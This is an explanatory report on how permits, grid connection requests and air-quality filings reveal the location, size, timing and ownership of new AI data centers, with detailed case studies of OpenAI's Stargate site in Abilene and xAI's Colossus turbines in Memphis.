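# Permits, Grid Connection Requests and Environmental Filings as Evidence of New AI Clusters

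## What an AI cluster needs and which public records it leaves

An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips at one site, networked to work together on one job, such as training a language model. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars and can draw as much electricity as a city. A cluster needs land, a power supply, cooling and backup generators, and in the United States most of these require approval from a county, a state agency or a utility regulator. Much of the record from these applications is open to anyone who knows which office to ask, and some of it dates from before the first building goes up.

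Residents and investors read these files, and AI developers might too. If two rival developers agree to hold back from a dangerous step until both have safeguards in place, each will worry that the other is secretly building the capacity to race ahead. That worry is easier to deal with before construction starts than after the chips are running. An outside monitor has much the same problem. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) treats the detection of undeclared facilities as a critical challenge for international agreements on AI. Information about these sites also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks them through satellite images and permits, estimates on its *AI data centers* page that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

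### What stands on the site

The chips sit in cabinets called racks. Nvidia's NVL72, a common model, holds 72 GPUs (the processors on which most AI systems run) in a rack a little over two metres tall, and those processors together draw more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Racks in data centers that do no AI work commonly draw about 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove that much heat from an AI rack, so coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to water. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release it to the air. Rows of diesel generators provide power when the main supply fails, and a substation connects the site to high-voltage lines. Some sites also have behind-the-meter power, which is generated on site and used there without passing through the public grid. Gas turbines provide it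 at Abilene, Texas, the first campus of OpenAI's Stargate project.

Epoch AI counts buildings as one AI data center if they are within roughly 10 km of each other and share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. A large data center in its database could therefore in principle contain several clusters. A permit will seldom show whether it does, because the network is inside the buildings and emits no pollution.

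### Why the unit is the megawatt

The size of an AI cluster is given in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or, for the largest sites, gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), because electricity is the constraint developers plan around and utilities have to ask about it. One gigawatt is roughly the average electricity use of Seattle. Floor area is a poor measure, since an AI rack can use ten times the power of an ordinary one in the same space. Chip counts would be better than floor area, but companies seldom publish them for a given site, and a new chip does far more computation than one from a few years ago.

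A figure in megawatts can refer to two different quantities. Facility power is the most electricity that a whole data center can draw, including cooling and losses. IT power is the part of facility power that reaches the computing equipment. The ratio between them is the peak PUE, short for power usage effectiveness:

peak PUE = facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, Amazon and other very large cloud companies, and 1.4 for everyone else. Operators tend to publish an ordinary PUE, which is based on average energy use over a period and is lower because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days. Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. Dividing the facility power of a 1,000 MW Google site by 1.09 gives 917 MW of IT power, while dividing it by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives 833 MW.

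Only part of the IT power goes to the AI chips, since ordinary processors, memory and network switches also use some. For systems built on Nvidia's GB200, Epoch AI estimates that a facility needs 2.44 watts at peak for every watt the GPUs use, so converting a megawatt figure into a number of chips takes several more steps.

Power figures are easy to misread, even for a site that journalists and researchers have watched closely. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 103 MW of IT power for each of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates the facility power of one building at 147 MW. The campus therefore has 824 MW of IT power and nearly 1.2 GW of facility power. *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) gives 200 MW for each of the first two buildings. Eight buildings of that size would total 1.6 GW, which does not match the 1.2 GW in the same article.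 Oracle posted in April 2026 that 200 MW was operating at Abilene, when Epoch AI counted two working buildings, so 200 MW is probably the IT power of the two combined.

These figures are all capacities. Epoch AI estimates that actual consumption averages 60 to 80% of capacity, because some equipment is idle or down for maintenance.

### Whose names may appear

A single site can involve a landowner, a developer that puts up the buildings, a utility that delivers the power, a chip owner, and a tenant that uses the chips. Sometimes one company fills most of these roles, but at Abilene nearly every role belongs to a different company. According to Robb, Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, and Crusoe puts up the buildings. Siegler, quoting a report in *The Information*, adds that the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment fund Primary Digital Infrastructure own part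 of the project, and that Oracle has leased it for 15 years and will rent the chips to OpenAI. The industry directory Baxtel's *OpenAI* lists AEP Texas as the utility.

OpenAI is the tenant here, although Oracle signed the lease. OpenAI owns neither the real estate nor the chips, so someone searching the property records for its name could easily miss what was to be its largest cluster.

### The usual order of approvals

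No federal statute provides a permit specifically for data centers, according to Ungovr's *United States*, an unofficial legal reference site. States do not keep one master file either. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) notes that no single agency approves a data center. The evidence is therefore spread across several offices that publish their records in different ways. A typical project passes through them in roughly this order.

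| Step | Who holds the record | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Land option, then purchase | Buyer and seller hold the option; the county recorder holds the deed | Option usually not; deed yes |
| Zoning and tax deal | City or county | Usually, with a hearing if the zoning has to change |
| Large-load request | Utility and grid operator | Rarely by project; some totals |
| Utility case | State utility commission | Yes, apart from confidential parts, but not every project needs a case |
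| Air permit | State or district air agency | Usually; public notice varies by state |
| Building permit | City or county building office | Often, in an online database |
| Connection | Utility and grid operator | Seldom, though the substation is visible from above |

Land acquisition for a data center can begin in private. *Legal and Property Rights Issues Associated with Data Centers* (McEowen, 2026) describes a farmer who gets a call from a consultant for an unnamed company. The consultant offers a three-year option to buy the land and asks the farmer to sign a confidentiality agreement at once. Because an option gives the company the right to buy later, the farmer's name can stay on the deed for years. The secrecy becomes harder to keep when someone applies to build, because a land-use application requires proof of ownership or the owner's authorization. Even then, the application may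 not name the eventual user, since an early buyer may be preparing the site for resale, according to *Beyond Price Per Acre* by the law firm Lowndes.

Zoning determines what an owner may build on a piece of land. In Utah, if the existing zoning already allows a data center, local governments generally handle the project administratively, without a hearing. If it does not, the elected council has to change the rules, and the planning commission holds a public hearing first. At the same stage, local governments may negotiate a development agreement or a tax abatement, which waives part of a project's property tax for some years. For example, *First Amendment to Development Agreement* (2025), from Chandler, Arizona, gives the location of a data center site, identifies its current owner as CPUS West Frye Road, LP and its developer as Lincoln Property Company, and cites the number under which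 the county recorded the original agreement. It does not identify who will run the computers.

A large-load request is a big customer's application to a utility or grid operator to draw power from the grid. It may well be the most informative record in the series, since the customer has to commit to a quantity and a date, but it is also among the least public. Henry's *Large Load Update* relays a total from ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, of more than 200 GW of demand under study, including 80 projects above 1 GW each. Such totals show the scale of demand but don't identify the customers. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and East, set 12 October 2026 as the start of a registry to which utilities must report large customers, as Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* describes, but the registry is meant for PJM's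 own planning. The rules for large-load requests are also changing, and six regional grid operators have filed proposals for new ones, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

If the utility needs the state commission's consent to a special contract or a new power plant, the commission opens a docket, the case file that holds the applications, testimony and orders. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says energy approvals are often the most time-consuming part of such a development, which gives an observer more time to find the filings. But in Utah, although the commission reviews certain large-load contracts in a public docket, the law does not require it to announce the individual project or invite comment, so an outsider has to search for it. Some private-generation arrangements there involve the commission little or not at all.

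The air permit comes next. It is official permission to build or run equipment that pollutes the air, and data centers normally need one for their diesel generators. Most generator fleets get a minor permit, a simplified permit for sources below a pollution threshold. Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center told Marketplace's *Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment requirements for data centers* (2026) that many of these sources are major industrial facilities whose owners accepted a cap on pollution to qualify. Utah gives the public at least 30 days to comment on a draft approval. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has proposed dropping the federal requirement that states notify the public of minor permits, and expects a final rule in 2027, according to Boston 25 News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark*. States could keep their own notice rules,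 so the same project would likely be easy to spot in some states and hard to spot in others.

Building permits come late but can give precise dates. A filing with the Texas licensing department gave 24 December 2025 as the completion date for four data halls in Abilene's second building, and Epoch AI found that date consistent with satellite images. The grid connection usually comes last, and most of its paperwork stays with the utility.

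Real projects often depart from this sequence. Many reviews run concurrently, according to Utah's overview, and at Abilene the first building was running before the larger, 1 GW substation was complete. Regulators have also begun to allow some construction before the air permit is issued. EPA guidance from September 2025 allows it on parts of a site unrelated to emissions, as Bloomberg Government's *EPA Issues Air Permit Guidance to Speed Data Center Projects* (2025) reported. Virginia followed in January 2026 with guidance that covers minor permits and, according to the news site Deceleration, allows work on the computer halls themselves if no generators go inside them. A building's walls may therefore be up before its air permit is issued.

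Lead times vary just as much. Rodgers Consulting's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) lists typical durations for Maryland, ranging from one or two months for a building permit to 12 to 24 months for a rezoning. Done one after another, the stages take between four and six and a half years, or 27 to 41 months if the project needs neither a rezoning nor a preliminary sketch plan. By contrast, xAI reportedly built its first Memphis cluster in 122 days.

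### Five questions to put to a record

An observer wants to know where a cluster will be, how big it will be, when it will start running, who owns it and who will use it. No single kind of record shows all five.

Location is the easiest to establish, since local applications concern a particular piece of land. Size is harder, partly because facility power gets confused with IT power, and partly because a large load need not be AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a utility can see a steady 10 MW load but cannot tell from its size whether it is an AI cluster, a factory or a large hospital. Far fewer facilities draw several hundred megawatts, so the ambiguity should shrink at that scale, though the load could still be a smelter.

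Dates in a filing are plans, and construction times can vary enough to change which company is ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. The shortest figure is a projection by xAI.

Different companies can own the land, the buildings and the chips, and the deed covers only what is fixed to the ground. The evidence is weakest on who uses the site. Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a site can fail to show who uses it and what share they use, because the rental deals are often secret. These deals can also change. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, but Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that it had sent the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft joined Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site. The two sites still total 2.1 GW, so anyone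 who had credited all of it to OpenAI would have had the location and size about right but assigned 900 MW to the wrong competitor.

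## Air permits and what they showed at Stargate in Abilene

The gas turbines and diesel generators that power a data center release nitrogen oxides (NOx), carbon monoxide, fine particles and greenhouse gases, so an application for an air permit has to describe them in enough detail for the agency to check the pollution figures. The application also gives outsiders a list of the machines with their ratings in megawatts. The agency has no reason to ask about the computer chips, which give off heat but no exhaust.

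That list was accurate at Abilene, but the total turbine capacity the press took from it was less than a third of the campus's capacity.

### From machines to tons per year

Which permit a site needs depends on its potential to emit, meaning the most pollution its equipment could release in a year. The calculation assumes that each machine runs at full load for every hour the permit allows:

potential emissions (tons per year) = emissions per hour at full load (pounds) × permitted hours per year ÷ 2,000

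The hourly figure often comes from the manufacturer and accounts for pollution controls such as selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia to break down NOx in the exhaust. The hours are partly the applicant's choice. For example, a diesel generator that releases 40 pounds of NOx an hour (an invented figure) would have potential emissions of 175 tons if it could run all 8,760 hours a year. If the owner accepts a legal limit of 150 hours, potential emissions fall to 3 tons, and the site could have about 80 such generators before it reached 250 tons.

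Backup generators sit idle most of the time, so the limit barely affects the owner. But it makes emissions in tons per year a poor guide to how much equipment a site has.

### Minor permits and major permits

In an August letter titled *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, Meszaros (2025) notified the state's air agency, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), that the Abilene site had a new permit holder. The state's records list the site as Longhorn. Meszaros works for the consultancy that prepared the site's applications, and TCEQ keeps the letter in the same file as those applications and the emails about them.

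The file shows that one site can need two approvals. New Source Review covers building equipment that pollutes. A federal operating permit, under Title V of the Clean Air Act, covers running a large source of pollution and collects the rules that apply to it in one document. TCEQ told local legislators in January 2025 that the operating permit does not authorize construction.

Operating permits and major construction review have different thresholds, so Abilene could count as a major source and still have only minor permits for its first machines. A site needs an operating permit once its potential emissions reach 100 tons a year of a pollutant such as NOx, and Abilene was above that for NOx, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds. For plants of this type, major construction review generally starts at 250 tons a year of a single pollutant in areas that meet the national air standards,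 and at lower levels in areas that do not.

For projects below the construction threshold, Texas offers two simplified permits, the permit by rule and the standard permit. Neither requires an environmental study, public notice or comment period, according to *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, a 2026 investigation by the climate news organization Floodlight. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight that states typically use the permit by rule for small, common projects such as gas stations, so that staff don't have to start from scratch each time.

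| Approval | What it does | Notice and review | Use at Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit by rule | Allows common equipment that meets conditions in an existing rule | No public notice or comment | Diesel generators and fuel tanks |
| Standard permit | Allows one class of equipment on conditions the state wrote in advance | No public notice or comment | First ten turbines |
| Major construction permit | Allows new equipment above the federal threshold | Environmental review, strict pollution controls, public comment | Application for 41 more turbines |
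| Federal operating permit | Allows the owner to run a major source | Newspaper notice; the public can comment or ask for a hearing | The site as a whole |

An observer who relies on public notices would therefore miss the first two rows, even though the records are open. At Abilene, the operating permit provided some of the missing information. Its application repeated the machine list from the minor permits, and TCEQ's letters to the legislators included a map link.

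### What the application disclosed

The operating-permit application of 23 January 2025 lists ten turbines and 18 diesel generators by make, model, rating and expected operating hours. A revision of 11 April added 44 generators.

| Machines | Number | MW each | Total MW | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 350 gas turbines | 5 | 38 | 190 | 8,760 |
| GE LM2500 gas turbines | 5 | 34.1 | 170.5 | 8,760 |
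| Diesel generators in the January application | 18 | 2 to 3 | 43.5 | 100 or 300, later 100 or 150 |
| Diesel generators added in April | 44 | 2.8 or 3 | 126.4 | 150 |

The turbines total 360.5 MW and the 62 generators 169.9 MW. In January, 12 of the generators had a limit of 300 hours a year, which the April revision halved. Generator capacity nearly quadrupled between the two versions, but the most electricity they could produce in a year rose only about two and a half times. The file does not give a reason for the lower limit, but it held down the pollution total as the fleet grew.

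Location is the easiest thing to get from the forms. They give coordinates to the nearest second, driving directions to the entrance and an industry code for data processing. They don't give a street address, but an architect's plan in the application lists it as 617 FM 2404. The plan is for a one-story data center of about 484,960 square feet, titled "Ludicrous Bldg 2". The trade publication Data Center Dynamics noted in January 2025 that the permit shared an address with Project Ludicrous, which many already believed was the first Stargate site.

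The applicant was Abilene DC 1, LLC, doing business as Crusoe Energy Systems, which made the developer easy to identify, but not the tenant. The site information form has fields for the company, a responsible official and a technical contact, and none for whoever will use the computers.

Drawings can also show plans that the machine list leaves out. The December 2024 layout of the power plant marks several items as "future", including a battery unit, a second pipeline and a diesel tank of about 35,000 barrels. The April revision listed a 40,000-barrel tank. The permit holder later asked to run the five GE turbines on diesel for up to 200 hours a year each, according to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* for permit 182267. Someone who had studied the drawing could have expected this request, or at least wondered why a gas plant needed so much diesel.

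### Dating the filings

The construction dates below come mainly from satellite images and permits that an energy analytics firm examined for Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Land clearing begins |
| 13 September 2024 | An engineer releases a drawing of the power plant for use in permitting |
| December 2024 | First building shell complete; work on the turbine site begins |
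| 21 January 2025 | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate |
| 22 January 2025 | Latest issue date of the standard permit for the turbines |
| 23 January 2025 | Application for the operating permit: 10 turbines, 18 generators |
| 11 April 2025 | Revised application: 10 turbines, 62 generators |
| 24 April 2025 | TCEQ completes the matching revision of the permit by rule |
| 24 June 2025 | The permits pass to a new holder |
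| September 2025 | First 200 MW of the data center in operation |
| 2025, by Floodlight's dating | Major application: 41 more turbines, 18 more generators |
| January 2026 | Crusoe finishes the first ten turbines |

Accounts differ on when the permits began, probably because they describe different documents. Floodlight dates the minor permits to 2024, while Cleanview's timeline lists an air permit application by Crusoe in January 2025. The January filing was for the operating permit, and it already cites registration numbers for both the turbines and the generators. In May 2025 TCEQ's reviewer told the applicant to list only the latest issue date for the turbine permit, 22 January, and to remove two earlier ones. Meszaros replied that the form no longer showed them.

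The turbine permit therefore existed before 22 January 2025, and 2024 is by far the most likely year for its first issuance. Three issuances in the first three weeks of January would be very unusual, and an engineer had released a drawing for permitting in September 2024. The exact date of the first issuance is unknown.

The January 2025 application lists only 18 generators. On 12 March a Crusoe employee told the reviewer that the company needed to add "some emergency generators", and the number rose to 62 in April. Floodlight wrongly describes the minor permits for ten turbines and 62 generators as though all of them dated from 2024.

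One form in the file also gives 4 September 2000 as the registration date for the generators, although they are much newer. That is the date of the version of the Texas rule that covers them, and the reviewer had asked for that date elsewhere in the application.

The operating-permit application came seven months after land clearing started, so satellite images would have revealed the site first, but it still preceded the first 200 MW by about eight months. Anyone who had searched TCEQ's database in late 2024 might have gained a few more months and found the power plant before OpenAI announced the project. Records that appear early enough to help count a site's computers can still come too late for residents who want to object to it. One neighbor told Floodlight that she learned of the data center only after construction had begun in the summer of 2024.

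The turbine dates were a poor guide to when the computers would start. The first part of the data center was running, presumably mostly on grid power, four months before Crusoe finished the turbines.

### Why 360 MW was too low

According to filings reported by Data Center Dynamics in January 2025, the gas plant could supply up to 360.5 MW and would cost up to $500 million. The planned campus has eight buildings and nearly 1.2 GW of facility power, so an estimate based on the turbines alone would be less than a third of the planned total.

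The wording of the application may have encouraged the mistake. Its process description is "based on the full buildout of the facility", which a reader could take to mean the whole campus. But the only buildings on the flow diagram are "Data Center 1 & 2", and the plant layout connects the GE turbines to building 1 and the Solar turbines to building 2. At Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building, two buildings need 294 MW, which ten turbines could supply even with one out of service. The filing was a fairly good guide to the first two buildings but contained almost nothing about the other six.

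The same diagram shows grid power entering the site, which is another reason not to treat the turbines' capacity as the site's total power. Crusoe has said that the data center draws primarily on the Texas grid, according to Cleanview. The turbines' purpose is less clear. The application that Data Center Dynamics saw described them as "primary and backup power", and their permit allows them to run all year. Crusoe told Floodlight that they would serve only as backup. Cleanview guesses that they may power training work first and become backup once the full grid connection is ready. The permit sets the maximum they can run, so it doesn't show which account is correct.

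The 62 diesel generators could together supply about 14% of 1.2 GW, and the turbines and generators combined about 44%. A conventional data center usually has enough generators for its entire load, plus some spares, because its customers expect it never to go down. A training run can save its progress and resume after an outage, and Cleanview similarly notes that training does not need the uptime guarantees that serving users does. A small diesel fleet is therefore weak evidence that an AI cluster has a small load.

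In the spring of 2025, the increase from 18 generators to 62 may have been a better clue than the turbine figure, which had not changed. A developer with two buildings to protect would have had little need for 44 more generators. This is an inference, because the machine list does not assign the generators to particular buildings.

Company announcements were consistent with this. Cleanview reports that Crusoe ordered ten GE turbines of this family in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, for a total of nearly 1 GW. Crusoe did not name the sites, but Cleanview suggested that most or all of these turbines and the Solar turbines, about 1.2 GW together, could be meant for Abilene. The match is suggestive, though Crusoe could have sent some of the turbines elsewhere.

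### The later application overshoots

The major application raised the total well above 1.2 GW. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* for permit 182126 describes it as additional generation for data center buildings on the site. The summary lists tons of each pollutant but not the number of turbines or their capacity in megawatts. Those figures are in the application itself, which the nonprofit tracker Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* uses as its source for 1,398 MW of new turbines, with a planned start in 2027. That is 34.1 MW for each of the 41 turbines Floodlight counted, the same rating as the GE turbines already on the site.

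A reader with only the summary could have made a rough estimate. The diesel application for the five GE turbines, which total 170.5 MW, lists the same pollutants, including 77.95 tons of NOx a year. The expansion's 760.33 tons is 9.75 times as much, and scaling capacity by that ratio gives about 1,660 MW. The same method gives about 1,200 MW from volatile organic compounds and about 1,800 MW from carbon monoxide. The actual turbine capacity is within that range, but the range is wide because the two applications differ in fuel and the expansion also includes diesel generators.

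Global Energy Monitor also lists 190.9 MW of diesel capacity under the expansion. If that covered only the 18 new generators, they would average more than 10 MW, several times the size of any generator in the earlier list. Subtracting the 169.9 MW of the first 62 generators leaves 21 MW, or an average of a little over 1 MW for the new ones. The figure therefore probably covers all 80 generators, and adding it to the earlier total would count the first 62 twice.

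With the expansion, the site would have about 1,760 MW of gas turbines, nearly 50% more than the facility power of the eight buildings. Some of the excess could be spare capacity for maintenance and for hot weather, when turbines produce less, and some could be for the adjacent 900 MW site that Microsoft has taken with Crusoe. TCEQ's summary does not identify the buildings, so the permit cannot show whose computers the new turbines would run. An estimate of the OpenAI campus's power based on turbine capacity would have been far too low in January 2025 and too high after the expansion application.

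### A new name on the permit

On 24 June 2025 the permits passed from Abilene DC 1, LLC to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association, which has an address in Chicago. Meszaros sent TCEQ a corrected draft permit on 15 July and the formal transfer papers a month later, so the public file lagged the change by several weeks.

A search for only the old company name would have missed the later filings. The new name does not include "Crusoe" either, and the transfer form lists the new holder as not an affiliate of the old one. However, the general counsel who signs for the association and the technical contact both have Crusoe email addresses. The major application is in the name of Crusoe Energy Systems LLC, so three names appear on permits for one site. Searching for TCEQ's site number, RN112029061, is safer because it is the same on all of them.

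### "Small first, big later"

Floodlight found at least 38 data centers in Texas that had received minor permits for on-site power since 2024. These permits cover more than 2,100 backup diesel generators, an average of about 55 per site, and nearly 2,500 tons of NOx a year. More than half of the data centers gave annual NOx estimates just under the level that would have required public input and a fuller review. A Vantage data center outside San Antonio received permission to emit 99.8 tons, against a threshold of 100.

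Figures so close to the limit suggest that applicants started from the limit and worked backwards to the permitted hours. This is legal if the limit is binding, but it makes the NOx total nearly useless as a measure of a site's size. Two sites could each show 99 tons even if one had twice as many generators, so an observer should read the machine list instead.

Generator permits also help locate data centers, and Business Insider used them in 2025 for a national count. Estimating computing capacity from generators is much harder. At Abilene's average of 2.7 MW per machine, the 2,100 generators at the 38 sites would have a capacity of about 5.8 GW. If diesel covered only 14% of the load at every site, as at Abilene, the sites would need around 40 GW, or more than 1 GW each, which is not credible. Backup practice differs too much between sites for one conversion factor to work.

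Critics make a more serious accusation, that developers obtain minor permits for a first phase, build it, and apply for the major permit once the project is too far along to stop. Floodlight calls this "small first, big later". Buckheit said Crusoe's staged applications could violate EPA's aggregation policies, under which regulators are supposed to evaluate a whole project at once, and that a single permit should have covered everything. EPA handbooks use the term "sham permits" for minor permits that come ahead of a major one. James Doty, who monitored air quality at TCEQ for nearly 30 years, doubted that the expansion was a last-minute decision. Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee now at the watchdog group Public Citizen, said that by the time the public can take part, the facility is already there.

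TCEQ did not answer Floodlight's specific questions but said it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, including those on public participation. Crusoe discussed the turbines' backup role, the project's contribution to Abilene's economy and its own commitment to being a responsible neighbor. Neither reply, as Floodlight reports them, explains why the applications came in stages. OpenAI did not respond.

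Some evidence in the file supports the critics. A drawing that predates the first operating-permit application had space for later equipment, and Crusoe had ordered ten GE turbines when the permit covered five. Floodlight adds that promotional material from May 2025 claimed contracts for 1.2 GW of power by the end of the year. But those contracts could have been for grid power, and Crusoe had not tied the turbine order to Abilene. Developers also build in phases for ordinary reasons, such as when a tenant has leased only the first buildings. Crusoe probably expected to need more power than its first permits covered, but the machine lists don't show whether it split the applications to avoid review.

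Whatever the motive, a minor permit in Texas is best read as showing the size of one phase, and observers have to recheck the file regularly to catch the next one. The major application gives more warning. Floodlight dates it to 2025, for turbines planned for 2027, and the law requires the state to invite comment on it.

### Permits that may have no tenant

The largest permits cover far more power than any cluster now running uses. Pacifico Energy's permit in Texas is for 7.65 GW of gas power, more than six times the facility power of the eight buildings at Abilene, and Fermi America's plans in the state involve 93 turbines. Developers may get permits on this scale before they have a tenant. It can make sense for them to apply for far more than they expect to build, because the paperwork costs very little compared with the turbines and a developer that already holds a permit has something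 to offer an AI company in a hurry.

This could be common, judging by the totals for Texas. Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor told Floodlight that the state has more than 80 GW of new gas plants in its construction pipeline, about half of it for data centers. Floodlight also reviewed permits for nine gas plants tied to Texas data centers and found that together they could emit more than 130 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Abilene's first ten turbines and 62 generators are permitted to emit about 1.6 million tons a year. At the same ratio of emissions to turbine capacity, the nine plants would have roughly 30 GW of capacity, or as much as 25 Abilene campuses. Developers may build some of these plants in full, but they would first have to find turbines and customers.

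Evidence from outside the permit helps to show whether a project is actually being built. By the time the Abilene application was filed in January 2025, contractors had been clearing land for seven months, the shell of the first building was up, and Crusoe had ordered turbines of the same family as those in its permit. A multi-gigawatt permit without any such evidence is a reason to keep watching the site, but it should add little or nothing to an estimate of computing capacity until a turbine order or a tenant appears.

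## Turbines that ran before they were permitted at xAI's Memphis site

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, started up its first data center, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, in the summer of 2024. The site ran gas turbines, but no air permit covered any of them until July 2025. An observer who relied on permits would have found nothing for about a year and would then have underestimated the site.

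### A year without a permit

xAI picked a vacant Electrolux factory in southwest Memphis in March 2024, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned compilation of documents from the permit dispute. A satellite image from 12 June already showed turbines, and the computers were running by July. xAI applied for an air permit in January 2025. On 2 July the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, granted one for 15 turbines.

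xAI had installed 35 by then, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), and a satellite image taken the day before the decision still showed at least 24. The Center represents opponents of the turbines, but Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*, also reported that the company had run as many as 35 without a permit.

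A search for "xAI" among permit holders would have missed even the 15 permitted turbines, because the permit belongs to CTC Property LLC, an affiliate that shares the Lakeway, Texas, mailing address xAI uses in its corporate filings.

### How outsiders counted the turbines

Local reporting established that the power plant existed. In *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*, Hardiman reported in the Daily Memphian that the turbines had no air permit, according to the health department, and that xAI had built a gas main to supply them. In August 2024 the Center and three community groups wrote to the department to demand enforcement.

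The capacity came from images taken from above. Analysts can sort the turbines by model, and each model has a known rating. An appendix to the later appeal against the permit does this for several dates. On 12 June 2024 it has 14 Caterpillar units of 5.2 MW each and two Solar SMT-130 units, for a total of 105.8 MW. That implies 16.5 MW for each Solar unit:

14 × 5.2 MW + 2 × 16.5 MW = 105.8 MW

According to the appeal, the site had 35 turbines totaling more than 420 MW at its peak in the spring of 2025. An ordinary photograph shows how many turbines are on a site but not whether they are running. Thermal images taken from aircraft helped determine this, because a running turbine is much hotter than an idle one.

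These counts are not exact. For the start of July 2025, the Center's press release gives a figure of at least 24 turbines, the appeal describes at least 22 in operation, and the figures in the compilation add up to 26. The compilation's total of 413 MW for 24 November 2024 also cannot be right, because its total for 1 July 2025 is lower, at 386.5 MW, even though its turbine counts show that capacity rose. According to those counts, xAI removed ten 5.2 MW turbines between the two dates and added seven 16.5 MW turbines and two larger ones from GE, a net increase of more than 63 MW. The November total should therefore be below 323 MW.

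### What the permit left out

The permit covers 15 SMT-130 turbines of 16.5 MW each, or 247.5 MW in total, which is less than 60% of the peak capacity inferred from images. The day before the health department issued the permit, only 11 turbines of that model were on site, with a combined capacity of 181.5 MW. The other 205 MW of capacity on site came from machines the permit did not cover.

xAI later removed 20 turbines and kept the 15 with permits, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The permit was therefore a better guide than the images to what xAI meant to keep, but finding out how much power was available for training in early 2025 required the images.

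As at Abilene, neither figure equals the site's facility power, because Colossus 1 also drew on the grid and some of the turbines may have been spares.

### The dispute over temporary turbines

Construction permits like those at Abilene apply only to stationary sources of pollution. The Clean Air Act treats nonroad engines, which include portable generators, separately. xAI relied on an exemption that, according to TechRadar's *Tough luck, Elon*, let an operator run a turbine without a permit for up to 364 days if the operator moved it within that time.

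xAI argued that its turbines were temporary and too small to need permits, and said that it was complying with the law. The health department agreed. In a letter released with the permit, it took the position that all temporary turbines are nonroad engines, whatever their size, and that "no exemption is needed" because the permit rules for stationary sources do not apply to them.

The Center responded, in an appeal it filed for the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and the local group Young, Gifted & Green, by citing the legal definition of a nonroad engine, which excludes any engine subject to the federal performance standards for new stationary sources. Those standards cover gas turbines that burn at least 10 million British thermal units (BTU) of fuel an hour, and the smallest ones at Memphis burn about 60 million. The standards also define a turbine as stationary if it does not propel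 itself while working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle to make it portable. On this reading, a turbine of that size needs a permit from the first day, even if it is on a trailer.

This is the stronger textual argument because the standards explicitly address portable turbines. According to the appeal, the health department quoted the definition of a nonroad engine but left out the part that refers to the standards.

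In the appeal, the Center also objected to the kind of permit. The health department had treated the 15 turbines as a new minor source, with potential emissions of 87.14 tons of NOx a year. The Center argued that the site was already a major source, because 11 turbines not covered by the permit could emit at least 560 tons, more than twice the 250-ton threshold. If so, the 15 turbines would have been a major modification, which requires a fuller review and stricter controls.

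The local air pollution board in Memphis did not rule on either argument. On 15 December 2025 it voted 6 to 1 to dismiss the appeal as moot, after xAI told it that the unpermitted turbines were gone. The health department's interpretation therefore stayed in place. The appellants had warned that this interpretation would let xAI bring in more temporary turbines without notifying the public or the department.

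### The second site, across the state line

xAI's second data center, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis. The first documents about its power supply gave a useful idea of the number of turbines but the wrong location. In May 2025 the Center released correspondence with the EPA in which xAI's consultant planned to model the pollution from 40 to 90 turbines at the data center's site on Tulane Road. The local chamber of commerce denied that turbines would go there. In June the Daily Memphian reported that turbines were accumulating on a vacant lot in Southaven, Mississippi.

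xAI built the plant in Southaven, about a mile from the data center and outside the health department's jurisdiction. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the deed, letters and other public records. MZX Tech LLC bought the land in July 2025. On 25 July an xAI executive told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) about plans to "build energy resources" there, starting with temporary turbines. Four days later MDEQ replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines needed no permit. It considered them "mobile" because they would stay on flatbed trailers, and "temporary" because each would be there for less than 12 months. Construction had begun by 1 August.

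MZX Tech is a Wyoming company based in Texas and wholly owned by xAI, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). Its name, like that of CTC Property in Memphis, does not identify the parent company. But the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) lists Brent Mayo as MZX Tech's manager, at xAI's address in Palo Alto, California. Mayo had signed his correspondence to MDEQ as a representative of xAI, which was enough to connect the two companies.

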